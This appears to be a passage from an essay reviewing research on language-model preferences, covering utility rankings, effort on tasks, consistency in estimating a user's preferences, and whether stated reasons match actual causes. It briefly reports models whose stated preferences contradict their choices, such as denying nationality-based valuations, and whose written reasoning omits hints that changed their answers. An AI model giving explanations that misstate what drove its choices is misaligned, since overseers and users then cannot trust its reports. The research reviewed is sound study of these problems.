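The method assumes part of its apparent result, because models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't say that they had no preference. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. An even split may therefore indicate indifference, incomplete preferences or a habit of choosing "A". But these limitations don't explain why the larger models' choices had almost no cycles.

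Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherent rankings in seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then tested whether these utilities affect anything besides the models' stated choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

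| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort vs no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better work when told to try harder, so they apparently weren't already doing their best, as a person who writes no better for a better cause might be. They also did worse work for causes that most people would consider harmful, so they didn't ignore the consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes without using the models' own rankings, picking ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

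Such rankings can still predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The ranking may therefore summarise how a model answers questions about what is better, without describing a goal it pursues in everything it does.

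### The same wish in two kinds of question

Language models' judgments about other people's preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose Nia tells her assistant what she wants from a flight, and its developers ask a language model to estimate the most she would pay for each option. It estimates $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop. If both flights cost $250, the price of the direct flight could then rise by $100 before she stopped preferring it. To be consistent, the model should also give $100 when asked directly how much the price could rise.

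Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this kind of check on six models, using flights, flats and hotel rooms. They allowed each item any value and assumed only that raising an offer's price makes it worse by the same amount. They averaged repeated answers so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. Large disagreements remained, especially between the two types of question, and no single utility function could reproduce the averages.

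This result differs from Mazeika and colleagues' because it concerns amounts of money rather than choices, and a user's preferences rather than the model's own. People have similar trouble, as the owners of coffee mugs showed. But many systems estimate a utility function from a model's answers and act on it. If Nia's assistant does this, the flight it books may depend on which type of question its developers chose.

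A utility function could fit both sets of answers if the description of each flight included the type of question, but developers could then no longer use one set to predict the other.

### Do stated reasons make a difference?

If Nia's assistant recommends a hotel because it is close to her grandfather's house, she will want to know whether the distance really affected the choice. There is some evidence that models' stated preferences are a poor guide to what they do. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing people differently by nationality, even though its choices imply that it does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and preferences inferred from those choices described their actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Zhou and Ackerman also cite 2025 work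 in which models often endorsed one position and acted on another.

Reasons need a separate test, because a model could report its preferences correctly and still be wrong about what produced them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention it. The shoppers with the stockings also failed to mention what had influenced their choice, but they explained it afterwards, while the models wrote their reasoning before answering.

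Reasoning that leaves something out may still affect the answer. When Levine and colleagues' models simulated a negotiation, they wrote more and got more of the hard cases right, which suggests that the reasoning helped. But the prompt also told them which moral standard to apply, and that alone might have changed their answers. Levine and colleagues accept that more work is needed to show whether the extra effort caused the improvement.

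An agent with explicit rules, such as Dargasz's robot, has an advantage in giving reasons because the rule it cites determined which moves it could make. An apple gatherer could likewise report the probability it assigns to a rule before it leaves an apple alone. A language model's explanation is more text from the same network, and the way the model generates it doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the one that led to its choice.

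Developers can still test such an explanation by changing the fact it cites, as an observer could test Nia's reason for going to Cardiff. If the assistant recommends the same hotel when her grandfather lives across town, and now praises the breakfast instead, the distance probably didn't determine the recommendation.
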